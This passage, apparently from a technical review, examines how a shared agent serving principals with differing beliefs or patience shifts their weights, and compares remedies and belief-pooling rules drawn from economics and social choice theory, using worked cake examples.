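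However, the bet appeals to both of them only because at least one overestimates what it is worth. Whatever the true probability of a red cake, exactly one of them gets the whole cake, so their true expected utilities from the bet add up to 30. Sharing would give them a total of 40, and going their separate ways would give them 50. At least one of them would refuse the bet if both knew the true probability.

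In a more everyday example from Critch, a guest agrees to record a podcast because most software companies are reasonably careful with people's data, but the host knows that this company is not. The guest finds out later, and would have declined if the host had mentioned it. An agent that runs for years can settle a small bet like this at every step, and a party with inaccurate beliefs loses some influence each time.

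In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) points out that the bargain is bad for the group when the agent is better informed than its principals. If a robot knows the cake is equally likely to be either colour, it knows that the bet is worth 15 to each principal and sharing is worth 20. The theorem still requires it to carry out the bet, because it must judge the principals' interests by their own beliefs. Pitis concludes that the parties should try to agree on probabilities first. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* goes further and questions whether the Pareto principle should carry as much authority when people have different beliefs, which is one reason some theorists would pool the beliefs.

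Filan defended rewarding good predictors by pointing out that the stock market does this every day and seems stable. Someone who knows little about individual companies can also buy a share of the whole market and do reasonably well. Critch answered that Occupy Wall Street was a revolt against this kind of system, in which the institutions that can afford the best predictions accumulate most of the resources. The comparison is also limited because people can choose how much to invest, while the principals of a shared agent stake their influence on every observation it makes. If they want to limit that risk, they have to write the limit into the policy at the start and accept that the policy may not be Pareto-optimal.

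One reviewer thought people would do this, since they often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them. Critch would like designers to help the parties share information before they commit. If Alice and Bob compared their evidence and agreed on the cake's colour, neither would want the bet, and with equal weights they would share the cake.

Critch reported in 2020 that the theorem had attracted interest from scattered individuals but no sustained research programme. Standard methods for training language models do not represent the quantities the theorem needs. Yang and colleagues explain that instruction tuning teaches a model to produce one best response for each context, and that the usual methods of learning from human preferences fit a single reward score to comparisons that may come from many people. Neither method keeps a separate utility function or set of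 beliefs for each principal, so there are no separate weights to move.

### Patience moves the weights as well

Weights can also move when the parties agree on every probability. Pitis gives the example of a person with a work part and a play part. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the work part, and a day of play is worth 0.5 to the play part. The work part values each day at 90% of the day before, while the play part values it at 50%. The totals below add up what each plan is worth to the two parts.

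| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the person repeats the calculation tomorrow, starting with equal weights, the best plan is still to play for one day and then work. Repeating this every day means the person never works, which is the worst plan in the table.

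To keep to the original plan, the person has to let the weights move. Each day multiplies the work part's weight by 0.9 and the play part's by 0.5, so the ratio of work's weight to play's grows by a factor of 1.8. By the second day, work has a weight of 0.27 and play 0.25, and the person works from then on. The work part comes to dominate because it is more patient, though it has made no predictions.

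Pitis proves that the problem is general. When parties discount the future at different rates, an agent that looks only at its present situation cannot both combine their preferences in Harsanyi's way and keep to its plans. It can do both if it stores one extra number for each party. Principals can also differ in patience, and Pitis sees no reason to assume that a couple sharing a household robot would discount the future equally.

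Economists had studied both causes of weight shift in markets before Critch's theorem. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* traces the work on beliefs to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, who conjectured in the 1950s that competitive markets move wealth towards traders with more realistic probabilities. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) showed that in a Pareto-optimal allocation, traders' beliefs and discount rates determine whose share of consumption dwindles to nothing in the long run.

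## How fast one party comes to dominate, and what slows it

Critch's theorem requires the agent to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to each observation. One party may take over after a few observations, after thousands, or never, depending on how far apart the parties' beliefs are and which are closer to the truth.

### The drift of the weights

The shift is easiest to follow as a sum of logarithms. Write R for the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's. After n observations,

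log Rₙ = log R₀ + log[P₁(o₁)/P₂(o₁)] + … + log[P₁(oₙ)/P₂(oₙ)],

where Pᵢ(oₖ) is the probability that party i gave to the k-th observation after seeing the earlier ones. A term is positive when Alice gave the observation a higher probability than Bob did.

Suppose the observations are independent and outcome s really occurs with probability q(s). The Kullback-Leibler divergence of party i's beliefs pᵢ from the truth is

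D(q‖pᵢ) = Σ q(s) × log[q(s)/pᵢ(s)],

summed over the possible outcomes. It is zero if the beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise. If the party ruled out something that can happen, it is infinite. On average, each observation changes log R by

D(q‖p₂) − D(q‖p₁).

This difference is the drift. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, derive the same expression for the wealth of two investors who each divide their money between assets in fixed proportions. By the law of large numbers, the drift eventually outweighs luck, and R then grows or shrinks exponentially. The party whose beliefs are closer to the truth comes to dominate, even if those beliefs are wrong.

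### One cake after another

Suppose the robot now divides a new cake every day, after seeing its colour. A whole cake is still worth 30 to either party, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Alice thinks each cake has a 60% chance of being red, Bob thinks 40%, and neither ever changes their mind. They start with equal weights.

Each red cake multiplies R by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each green one divides it by 1.5. The weights therefore depend only on red's lead, which is the number of red cakes minus the number of green ones through today.

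| Red's lead | R | Alice's weight | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Shares the cake |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | Shares the cake |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.692 | Gives Alice the cake |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.884 | Gives Alice the cake |
| 10 | 57.7 | 0.983 | Gives Alice the cake |

The robot gives Alice the whole cake once her weight passes 2/3, so it shares until one colour leads by two. Alice gets the whole cake whether her lead is two or ten, but the robot would share again after one green cake in the first case and only after nine in a row in the second.

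If Alice is right, red's lead grows by one every five cakes on average. The drift is 0.2 × log 1.5, or about 0.081 per cake, so R reaches 99 after about 57 cakes. If 55% of the cakes are red, both parties are wrong, but Alice is closer, so she still gains at half that speed. With the 90% and 10% beliefs of the original example, the drift would be 1.76 if Alice were right, and R would pass 99 within three cakes.

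A party's weight falls much more slowly when its error is small. If Alice is right and Bob's probability is off by ε, the drift is at least 2ε², and it stays close to that when neither colour is rare. Bob's error of 0.2 reduces his weight to 0.01 after about 57 cakes, but an error of 0.1 would take about 228 cakes to do the same. Easley and colleagues use the same bound to estimate how long a slightly mistaken investor can keep a large share of a market.

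Luck matters most at the start. Even if Alice is right, there is a 4/9 chance that green will lead by two at some point, which would give Bob at least one whole cake.

If the colours are really 50/50, Alice and Bob are equally far from the truth, so the lead is a random walk with no drift. It keeps returning to zero but also eventually reaches every size in both directions. Neither party wins permanently, but they rarely share. The robot has only an 8% chance of splitting the hundredth cake between them, and over a long run there is about a 41% chance that one party is ahead more than 90% of the time.

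### Why each party expects to gain

Alice's weight after the first cake will be 0.6 if the cake is red and 0.4 if it is green. By her own beliefs, she expects her weight to be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Bob also expects his own weight to be 0.52. The two expectations add up to more than 1, so at least one must be too high.

More generally, Alice expects log R to rise by D(p₁‖p₂) with each observation, and this is positive whenever she and Bob disagree. She also sees little risk of a large loss. By her beliefs, the average value of P₂(o)/P₁(o) is

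Σ p₁(s) × [p₂(s)/p₁(s)] = 1,

so the ratio of Bob's weight to hers stays the same on average, with his rare large gains balancing his frequent losses. It follows that the chance of this ratio ever growing by a factor of k is at most 1/k, however long the agent runs. Alice therefore sees at most a 1% chance that the weights will ever move against her by a factor of 100. Bob thinks the same about himself, which is why both can happily accept a policy that will probably leave one of them with nothing.

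### Weight as a gambler's money

The weights shift the way money moves between gamblers who follow the Kelly rule, each staking whatever amount maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. In Garrabrant's example, two people have $100 each and can bet on a coin flip at even odds. The first gives heads a 60% chance and the second gives it 10%.

At even odds, the Kelly rule amounts to dividing all one's money between the two sides in proportion to their probabilities. The first person puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, a net bet of $20 on heads. The second puts $10 on heads and $90 on tails, a net bet of $80 on tails. The coin lands heads, leaving them with $120 and $20. The ratio of their wealth goes from 1:1 to 6:1, which is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to heads.

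Garrabrant adds a third person, who has $200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right. This person gives heads a 35% chance and bets $60 on tails. The coin lands heads, leaving the third person with $140, the same as the other two have between them. After updating on that toss, the third person gives heads a chance of about 53% and bets $8 on it. The first gambler now bets $24 on heads and the second bets $16 on tails, for the same net bet of $8 on heads. Together, the two gamblers bet like one person who is using Bayes' rule to learn which of them to trust.

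In this example, someone else offers the odds and gains $60. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies gamblers who bet only with one another. The market price of a bet is then the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. Once the outcome is known, each gambler's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave that outcome, divided by the market's probability for it. At a price of 0.35, Garrabrant's pair would end up with about $171 and $29, again a ratio of 6:1 but with nothing lost to the house.

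Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 such gamblers with equal starting wealth and fixed beliefs drawn at random. After 15 rounds in which the event happened 10 times, the richest were those who gave it a probability of about 2/3.

### A bet that one party would refuse

A party can want the policy as a whole and still dislike a particular bet within it. In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, an online post, Demski points out that a party's utility usually doesn't rise smoothly with its weight. Most small changes in weight have no effect, but one that passes a tipping point can alter the agent's whole plan. A selfish party would therefore ignore some bets, refuse others and seek out a few, whereas the Pareto-optimal policy makes it bet by the same simple rule every time.

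This can hurt Alice. Suppose there are only two cakes, and the first is green. The robot shares it between Alice and Bob, and Alice's weight falls to 0.4. If the second cake is also green, Bob gets all of it, and if it is red, they share it. By her own beliefs, Alice now expects 0.6 × 20 = 12 from the second cake. She would get 20 if the weights stayed the same from here, so she would refuse this bet if she could. By his beliefs, Bob expects 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 26.

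Before the first cake, though, Alice thought she was more likely than Bob to come out ahead. She expected 0.6 × 26 + 0.4 × 12 = 20.4 from the second cake, slightly more than the 20 she would get from sharing, and Bob expected the same for himself. Demski calls such bets altruistic because the party makes them for the good of the coalition.

With one cake left, Alice would rather freeze the weights than carry on with the deal, but with hundreds left she would rather carry on, because she expects to overtake Bob and then get nearly every cake. A deal of this kind is therefore most at risk near its end, when a party that is behind has no time left to recover.

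### Which traders survive in a market

Economists who study weight shifts in markets call the process market selection. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) starts from Lawrence Blume and David Easley's earlier result that, among traders who save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their next returns end up with all the wealth. If nobody does this, the most accurate forecasters may not win. Sandroni lets traders choose how much to save. According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), the result is that if traders are equally patient and some forecast correctly, only the correct forecasters survive.

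The result of Blume and Easley for Pareto-optimal allocations extends this to any economy whose total resources stay within fixed bounds. It therefore covers any competitive market that is complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, a conference draft, sum up each trader's prospects in a survival index for the case of independent observations:

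log βᵢ − D(q‖pᵢ),

where βᵢ is the value trader i puts on next period's consumption relative to this period's. Any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero. Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

A patient party with wrong beliefs can outlast a less patient one with correct beliefs. Suppose Alice correctly believes that 60% of cakes are red but values each day at only 90% of the day before, while Bob is wrong about the cakes but values each day at 98%. Alice's index is log 0.90, or about −0.105. Bob's is log 0.98 minus a penalty of 0.081 for his bad forecasts, or about −0.101. His index is slightly higher, so he survives and Alice vanishes. In an agent they shared, the weights would likewise drift toward Bob.

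If two traders tie for the highest index, both survive, and each has nearly everything at some times and almost nothing at others, like Alice and Bob when the colours are 50/50. But Blume and Easley show that if more traders tie and there are more than three possible outcomes, a trader whose beliefs lie between those of the others vanishes. This is because, whichever way the random walk goes, someone with more extreme beliefs does better.

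**Wealth and weight** are closely related in these models. In a Pareto-optimal allocation, the following product is the same for every trader i after any history h of t periods:

λᵢ × βᵢᵗ × Pᵢ(h) × (trader i's marginal utility),

where λᵢ is a fixed starting weight and marginal utility is the value of a little more consumption. The first three factors make up the trader's current weight, just as in Critch's theorem with patience included. When the weight falls towards zero, marginal utility has to grow without limit, and the models assume that this happens only as consumption itself approaches zero.

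How quickly consumption falls depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, the traders' consumption is in the same ratio as their weights. If the utility of consuming c is −1/c, consumption is proportional to the square root of the weight, so weights of 99:1 give consumption of only about 10:1. The loser does much worse in the cake example. Bob's first slice isn't infinitely valuable to him, so the robot gives him nothing once his weight drops below 1/3.

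There is another difference. Traders spend money to get what they want, whereas Demski compares weights to exchange rates, which nobody spends.

Mistaken traders can survive when markets are incomplete. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, some traders are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. The traders with accurate beliefs sensibly consume more now and save less, which eventually drives them out of the market. Markets are complete in the model of *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011), yet some traders who think a signal's correlation is negative survive, while others who correctly think it is positive but overestimate it die out.

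### When no party comes to dominate

Parties that learn from the same observations may stop disagreeing before either has gained much. Suppose Alice starts as if she had already seen ten cakes, six of them red, and Bob as if he had seen ten, four of them red. Their first forecasts are again 60% and 40%, but both now update as the cakes arrive. After r red and g green cakes, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is

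R = (r + 5)(r + 4) ÷ [(g + 5)(g + 4)].

In the long run, R approaches (r/g)². If 55% of the cakes are red, R settles at about 1.5 and the robot ends up sharing every cake, whereas with fixed beliefs Alice would have taken over. If 60% are red, R settles at 2.25, just enough for Alice to get nearly every cake, although Bob's weight stays at about 0.31.

A party can learn the truth and still be dominated if it learns too slowly. Suppose Alice knows from the start that 60% of cakes are red, while Bob begins by treating every proportion as possible. His forecasts approach hers, but his early errors add up. R grows roughly as the square root of the number of cakes, so a hundred times as many cakes raise it only about tenfold. Easley and colleagues show that an investor in Bob's position eventually vanishes. An investor survives only if the logarithm of its wealth never falls behind that of any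 competitor by more than some fixed amount.

They also find that small mistakes in learning can ruin an investor, even if the mistakes average out to zero. One of their investors considers two hypotheses, one of which is true, but randomly gives each new piece of evidence slightly too much or too little weight. This investor never settles on the truth, and loses out to any competitor that does. This matters for a shared agent because the original deal fixes how each party will learn, including any flaw in its method.

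The agent may also stop running before anyone dominates. With 60/40 beliefs, even a party that is right leads by only two on average after ten cakes. The survival theorems describe only what happens in the limit.

Finally, the weights may shift a lot without changing any decision. If half a cake were worth 28 instead of 20, the robot would share until one colour led by seven. The weights don't matter when the same action is best for everyone.

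### Holding the weights back

Parties who dislike the prospect of dominance could merge their beliefs, so that there is nothing left to bet on. They could also keep their beliefs and change how the weights move. Three such rules are:

- A floor: no party's weight may fall below a set level.
- A fixed share: after each update, every party gives up the same fraction of its weight, and the agent divides the total equally among them.
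- Partial stakes: each party bets only a fraction of its weight. With half stakes, its new weight is halfway between its old weight and the one Bayes' rule would give.

The fixed-share rule comes from online learning, the study of forecasting one step at a time. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, designed methods for combining several experts' forecasts when the best expert may change over time. An expert whose weight has shrunk to almost nothing would take too long to recover when it becomes the best, and returning a share of the weight at each step prevents this. A floor on the weights has a similar effect. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) gives one version, which moves the weights only as far as needed to get them all above the floor. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels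 no regret)*, prove nearly the same guarantee of accuracy for both rules.

Partial stakes correspond to what gamblers call fractional Kelly betting. Garrabrant interprets a half-Kelly bettor as two agents with half the money each, one of whom bets on the bettor's own opinion while the other defers to the market and doesn't bet. Whenever the opinion proves right, the first agent gets richer, but the bettor then divides the money equally again, which gives half of the first agent's winnings to the second.

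The next table compares these rules over four cakes. The floor is 4/13 (about 0.31), the weight of a party that is behind by two, and the fixed share is 10%. The first two columns of figures give each party's total utility from the four cakes. The last column shows how many green cakes in a row it would take, after ten red ones, for the robot to share again.

| Rule | Expected by each party's own beliefs | Average if the colours are 50/50 | Green cakes needed |
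|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight shift | 82.45 | 73.13 | 9 |
| Floor | 82.35 | 73.75 | 1 |
| Fixed share | 81.76 | 77.50 | 3 |
| Half stakes | 80.78 | 79.38 | 6 |
| Always share | 80.00 | 80.00 | 0 |

Ex ante, Alice and Bob both expect to do worse under every remedy than under the full weight shift, as the theorem leads us to expect. If the colours are in fact 50/50, the order is reversed, and both do best by always sharing. The remedies therefore act as insurance against a case that each party thinks is unlikely.

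The floor only slightly reduces what each party expects to get here because there are only four cakes. Over a very long run, each party expects nearly 30 per cake with the full weight shift, but about 22.3 with the floor. If Alice turns out to be right, though, the floor still gives Bob about 13 per cake in the long run, while the full shift would leave him with almost nothing.

With half stakes, the party with better beliefs still comes to dominate if it is exactly right, but more slowly. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting a fraction of the Kelly amount is the same as betting the full amount on a mixture of one's own belief and the market price. As Alice's weight approaches 1, Bob bets as if his belief were close to 50%, halfway between his own 40% and her 60%. This halves his error and cuts the drift to about a quarter.

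Half stakes help more when the truth lies between the two beliefs. Suppose the colours are 50/50 and Alice's weight is 0.9. The weighted average belief is then 58% red, so she bets as if she believed 59%, and Bob bets as if he believed 49%. Bob's bets are now more accurate, so the weights tend to move back towards the middle. In simulations with stakes of one fifth, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that wealth stayed much more evenly spread than under full Kelly betting. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* uses a related idea, letting some traders' beliefs depend on the market consensus, to explain how different beliefs can persist in a market.

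In Critch's proof, a hidden coin decides whether Alice's or Bob's view of the world is correct. The fixed-share rule, which returns 10% of the weights at each step, would match Bayes' rule if there were a 10% chance each day that someone tossed a fair coin again to decide whose view is correct from then on. Neither Alice nor Bob believes this, so by their own beliefs the rule wastes information. If they thought the bakery might change its habits, they could include that in their forecasts, and the ordinary weight shift would account for it.

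A gentler version returns less weight as time passes. Easley and colleagues propose adding 1/t² to every weight after the t-th update and then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. While the world stays the same, an investor who uses this rule to weigh competing hypotheses does almost as well as with ordinary Bayesian learning, and recovers much faster after a change. Applied to Alice and Bob, the rule would still let one of them dominate. But after 1,000 cakes, the loser's weight would be at least about one in a million, and from there about 34 cakes of the right colour would restore equality. Under the full weight shift, Bob would need about 200 if Alice had been right all along.

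Whether the insurance is worthwhile depends on how much the parties' own expectations should count. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a new welfare standard for comparing financial markets when people's beliefs differ. They use it to argue that restrictions such as borrowing limits can be worthwhile, even though these stop people from making some of the bets they want. Alice and Bob could reason similarly and accept a floor, since each knows that at least one of them is mistaken. But to agree on a floor, each must give some credence to being the one who is wrong, and the beliefs they bet with assign that very little probability.

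## Pooling beliefs instead of letting the parties bet

Floors and partial stakes limit what Alice and Bob can lose when their robot bets a cake on its colour, but the robot still bets. It could instead merge their beliefs into one set of probabilities and act on that, which would leave no disagreement to bet on. Alice and Bob would then each expect to get less than they would from the bet. The main argument for accepting this is that a shared agent should not respect every kind of agreement.

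### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that a group need not follow its members' unanimous preferences if the unanimity is spurious, meaning that they prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. In a similar example from 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler described two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each expects to win.

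Alice and Bob both want the cake bet only because she is 90% sure of red and he is 90% sure of green. If they both gave red probability p, the bet would be worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob. Alice would prefer the bet to sharing only if p were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3, so no value of p would make them both prefer the bet.

### Telling a bet from a useful deal

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, by Gilboa, Schmeidler and Larry Samuelson, turns the objection into a test. A new policy counts as an improvement on an old one only if it meets two conditions:

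- every party whom the change affects prefers the new policy by its own beliefs;
- there is some single set of probabilities under which all of them would still prefer it.

The cake bet meets the first condition and fails the second. Parties who disagree can still make deals that meet both, because they don't have to hold the shared probabilities. In one example, Agnes gives her start-up a 90% chance of success, and Barry, an investor, gives it 30%. Success would bring a $10 million profit, and failure would lose the initial $1 million. Barry puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. Both would gain at any shared probability of success above 1/6, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement. It lets Agnes transfer to Barry a risk that she is unwilling to bear.

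The robot's plan of gardening on dry days and cleaning the kitchen on wet ones can also pass. If Alice gives rain an 80% chance and Bob gives it 40%, both prefer this plan to a daily coin toss between the jobs. If they instead shared any probability of rain between 50% and 83%, both would still prefer the plan. The plan depends on the weather because gardening is worth more to Bob when it is dry.

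We can also check the second condition without knowing anyone's beliefs. A change fails the condition if, for some fixed set of weights, it doesn't raise the parties' weighted total in any state. With equal weights, the bet lowers the total from 40 to 30 whether the cake is red or green.

The test's result can depend on which states the theorist lists. Suppose Abigail and Bart will each have 2 units unless they make a joint investment, which would give Abigail 3 and Bart 0 in the first state, Abigail 0 and Bart 3 in the second, and each of them 4 in the third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second. The investment passes the test because both would want it if they thought the three states equally likely, even though both think the third is impossible. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, also argue that the test may be too narrow for people who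 are not Bayesian.

The test stops the bet from counting as an improvement on sharing, but it doesn't rank sharing above the bet, because both parties still prefer to bet. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) proposes a criterion that does. It assumes a planner who is sure that someone's beliefs are distorted but doesn't know whose. The planner compares the options under each party's beliefs and under every weighted average of them, always applying the same beliefs to everyone. One option is better than another if its total utility is never lower and is sometimes higher. If the parties' utilities are weighted equally, sharing gives a total of 40 and the bet gives 30 under all of these beliefs.

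A second version of their criterion doesn't need weights. An option is inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative would be better for someone and worse for no one. By Alice's beliefs, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. A lottery that doesn't depend on the cake's colour, giving her the whole cake with a probability of 70% and otherwise sharing it, would be worth 27 to her and 6 to him. Such an alternative exists for every other probability of red too, so the bet is inefficient.

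### May a planner overrule the bet?

Alice and Bob can reply that each knows what the other believes and accepts the risk. Brunnermeier and colleagues admit that their criterion is paternalistic, since it ignores what the parties expect by their own beliefs. But they also point out that each party expects to win at the other's expense. By Alice's own beliefs, the bet raises her utility by 7 and lowers Bob's by 17. His consent makes the bet easier to defend, but she thinks he consents only because he is mistaken.

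The criterion also assumes that someone has made an error, such as reacting too strongly to weak evidence. Brunnermeier and colleagues set aside people who disagree only because they started from different priors, which is Critch's explanation for lasting disagreement. Someone who thinks such priors can be equally reasonable has less reason to overrule the bet.

A planner can stay neutral about the cake because sharing has the higher total under any probability. Other cases are harder. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe a $100 bet between economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure the filling was natural, and Wilson was 90% sure it was artificial. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

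In a variation, Wilson is 90% sure that the pillow contains poison, and removing a poisonous pillow is worth $100. The pair's expected total is now a gain of $85 under Wilson's beliefs and a loss of $35 under Stiglitz's. The criterion is therefore inconclusive, and Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene. A shared robot that has to decide whether to cut the pillow needs a probability of its own, because leaving the pillow alone is also a decision.

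Another objection is that beliefs may be impossible to separate from wishes. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, notes that people's choices no longer reveal their beliefs if their utilities may depend on the state of the world. Alice may be 90% sure of red and like all cakes equally. Or she may think the colours equally likely but value a whole red cake at 54 and a whole green one at 6, with half-cakes in proportion. Both descriptions imply the same choices between policies. If the second is right, and something similar is true of Bob, the bet is an ordinary trade between people with different tastes.

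*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* answers that people criticize one another's probabilities and revise their own when they learn something, which they rarely do with tastes. This answer helps with principals, who can explain why they want the bet. It helps less with the parts of one mind, because a theorist who can't question the parts may have no way to tell a mistaken belief from an unusual taste.

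### One belief and one utility function

Suppose the robot must be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, with one set of probabilities and one utility function. Harsanyi's theorem covers this case if the parties have the same beliefs. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) found that the theorem does not extend to parties with different beliefs.

The cake example shows where the conflict comes from. Compare two policies under which Bob never gets any cake:

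- The robot gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and throws it away if it is green.
- Whatever the colour, the robot gives Alice the whole cake with a probability of 90% and otherwise throws it away.

Each policy is worth 27 to Alice and nothing to Bob, so under the full Pareto principle the robot must be indifferent between them. If it gives Alice's utility any weight, it must give red a probability of 90%. If Bob is instead the only possible recipient, and the second policy uses a probability of 10%, the same reasoning requires the robot to give red a probability of 10% if it gives Bob's utility any weight. It can't give red both probabilities, so it must ignore Alice's utility, ignore Bob's, or violate the Pareto principle.

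Critch's agent avoids the choice by keeping separate beliefs and a separate utility function for each party. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler instead weaken the Pareto principle so that it applies only when everyone gives the same probabilities to the events that the options depend on, which excludes bets on the cake's colour. The result, as Pivato and Tchouante (2024) summarize it in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, is that the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs.

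### Averaging before or after the evidence

A weighted average of probabilities is called linear pooling. The group's probability for an event A is

P(A) = v₁P₁(A) + v₂P₂(A) + … + vₙPₙ(A),

where the belief weights vᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. They are separate from the weights on the parties' utilities. Geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, multiplies the probabilities of each state s of the world:

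P(s) = k × P₁(s)^v₁ × P₂(s)^v₂ × … × Pₙ(s)^vₙ.

The factor k makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the bakery has hired a new baker, and Bob thinks the probability is 0.4. They then see a wedding cake in the window. Both think this had a probability of 0.9 if there is a new baker and 0.3 if there isn't. The table uses equal belief weights.

| Probability of a new baker | Before the wedding cake | After it |
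|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.800 | 0.923 |
| Bob | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| Average of their current probabilities | 0.600 | 0.795 |
| First average, updated by Bayes' rule | 0.600 | 0.818 |
| Geometric pool, in either order | 0.620 | 0.830 |

Averaging beliefs before updating them gives a different result from updating first, unless the belief weights change too. Alice had given the wedding cake an overall probability of 0.78, and Bob had given it 0.54. Multiplying their equal belief weights by these probabilities and rescaling gives new weights of 0.59 and 0.41. Averaging their updated beliefs, 0.923 and 0.667, with the new weights gives 0.818, the same result as averaging first. This is the weight shift from Critch's theorem, applied to beliefs alone, and a linear mixture needs it to stay Bayesian.

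Geometric pooling with fixed weights gives the same result whether the evidence comes before or after pooling. Suppose Alice's odds on a new baker start at 4 and Bob's at 2/3. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean, about 1.63. The evidence from the wedding cake triples everyone's odds. Tripling the pooled odds gives about 4.9, and so does pooling Alice's and Bob's new odds of 12 and 2.

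Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) show in *Groupthink* how a stockbroker could profit from a group that averages its members' current beliefs. The board of an imaginary company, Acme, has two equal blocs. One bloc thinks an anvil factory has a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory has a 1/3 chance, and the other thinks the reverse. Both think each factory's success is independent of the other's.

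The stockbroker charges $20,000 for a bet that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Each bloc gives this a probability of 5/9, so the board buys the bet. If the anvil factory fails, she charges another $18,000 for a bet that pays $37,000 if the balloon factory also fails. The blocs' average probability for this is 1/2, so the board buys again. It has paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory succeeds, she instead sells a bet that the balloon factory will also succeed, and makes the same $1,000 profit.

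Moving the belief weights prevents the loss. The bloc that was pessimistic about anvils gave their failure twice the probability that the other bloc did, so its weight doubles relative to the other's. The board then gives the balloon factory a 4/9 chance of failing, which makes the second bet worth only about $16,400, so the board turns it down. A board that used geometric pooling would refuse the first bet, because it would give each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, making that bet worth $18,500.

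To adjust the weights correctly, the agent has to remember how well each party predicted the evidence. Dietrich notes that the parties' current beliefs aren't enough to set the weights. Two parties can reach the same beliefs by different routes, and one may have predicted the evidence better than the other. Russell and colleagues suggest averaging the parties' priors and then updating on the evidence, which has the same effect.

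An agent that pools the parties' beliefs can separate their forecasts from their wishes. Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day, Alice always gives red a 60% chance and Bob always gives it 40%. If Alice is right, the robot's forecasts approach hers, and Bob's beliefs eventually stop affecting them. But if the weights on their utilities stay equal, the robot keeps giving each of them half of every cake.

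### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich asks how a group can be rational both at any one time and over time if its preferences depend only on its members' current preferences. The theorem assumes at least three possible states of the world, with at least one that nobody rules out. It then imposes four conditions:

- The group always maximizes expected utility, with one set of probabilities and one utility function.
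- When everyone learns the same fact, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
- If the members have identical beliefs about everything and are all indifferent between two options, so is the group (minimal Pareto).
- Small changes in the members' preferences never cause a jump in the group's preferences (continuity).

Only linear-geometric rules meet these conditions. They add utilities with one set of weights and pool probabilities geometrically with another. Both sets can depend on the members' utility functions but not on their beliefs, so nothing the agent observes can shift the weights.

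In the first half of the proof, Dietrich shows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. When everyone learns a fact, the group's probabilities may change, but its utility function does not. Any two sets of beliefs the members might hold can be linked by a short chain of such updates, some of them run backwards, so the group's utility function is the same whatever its members believe. When they all believe the same things, minimal Pareto and Harsanyi's theorem imply that it is a weighted sum, so it must be one in every other case too.

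The second half concerns probabilities. Suppose everyone learns that the cake is either red or green. Only the odds between these two colours still matter, so the group's odds must be some function f of Alice's odds and Bob's odds. Dietrich shows that the same function applies to every pair of states. Now add a third possible colour, blue. Anyone's odds of red against blue are their odds of red against green multiplied by their odds of green against blue. This has to hold for the group as well, so

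f(x₁y₁, x₂y₂) = f(x₁, x₂) × f(y₁, y₂).

The only continuous functions that do this have the form x₁^a × x₂^b, which is geometric pooling. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the group must share them, so a and b add up to 1.

The group gives up the Pareto principle when its members' beliefs differ. A robot that pools geometrically with equal weights gives red a probability of 1/2 and shares the cake, although Alice and Bob would both rather bet. The group can even overrule members who agree on the relevant probability. Both of Acme's blocs give exactly one success a probability of 5/9, so the weaker Pareto principle of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would require the board to buy the first bet, but a board that pools geometrically refuses it.

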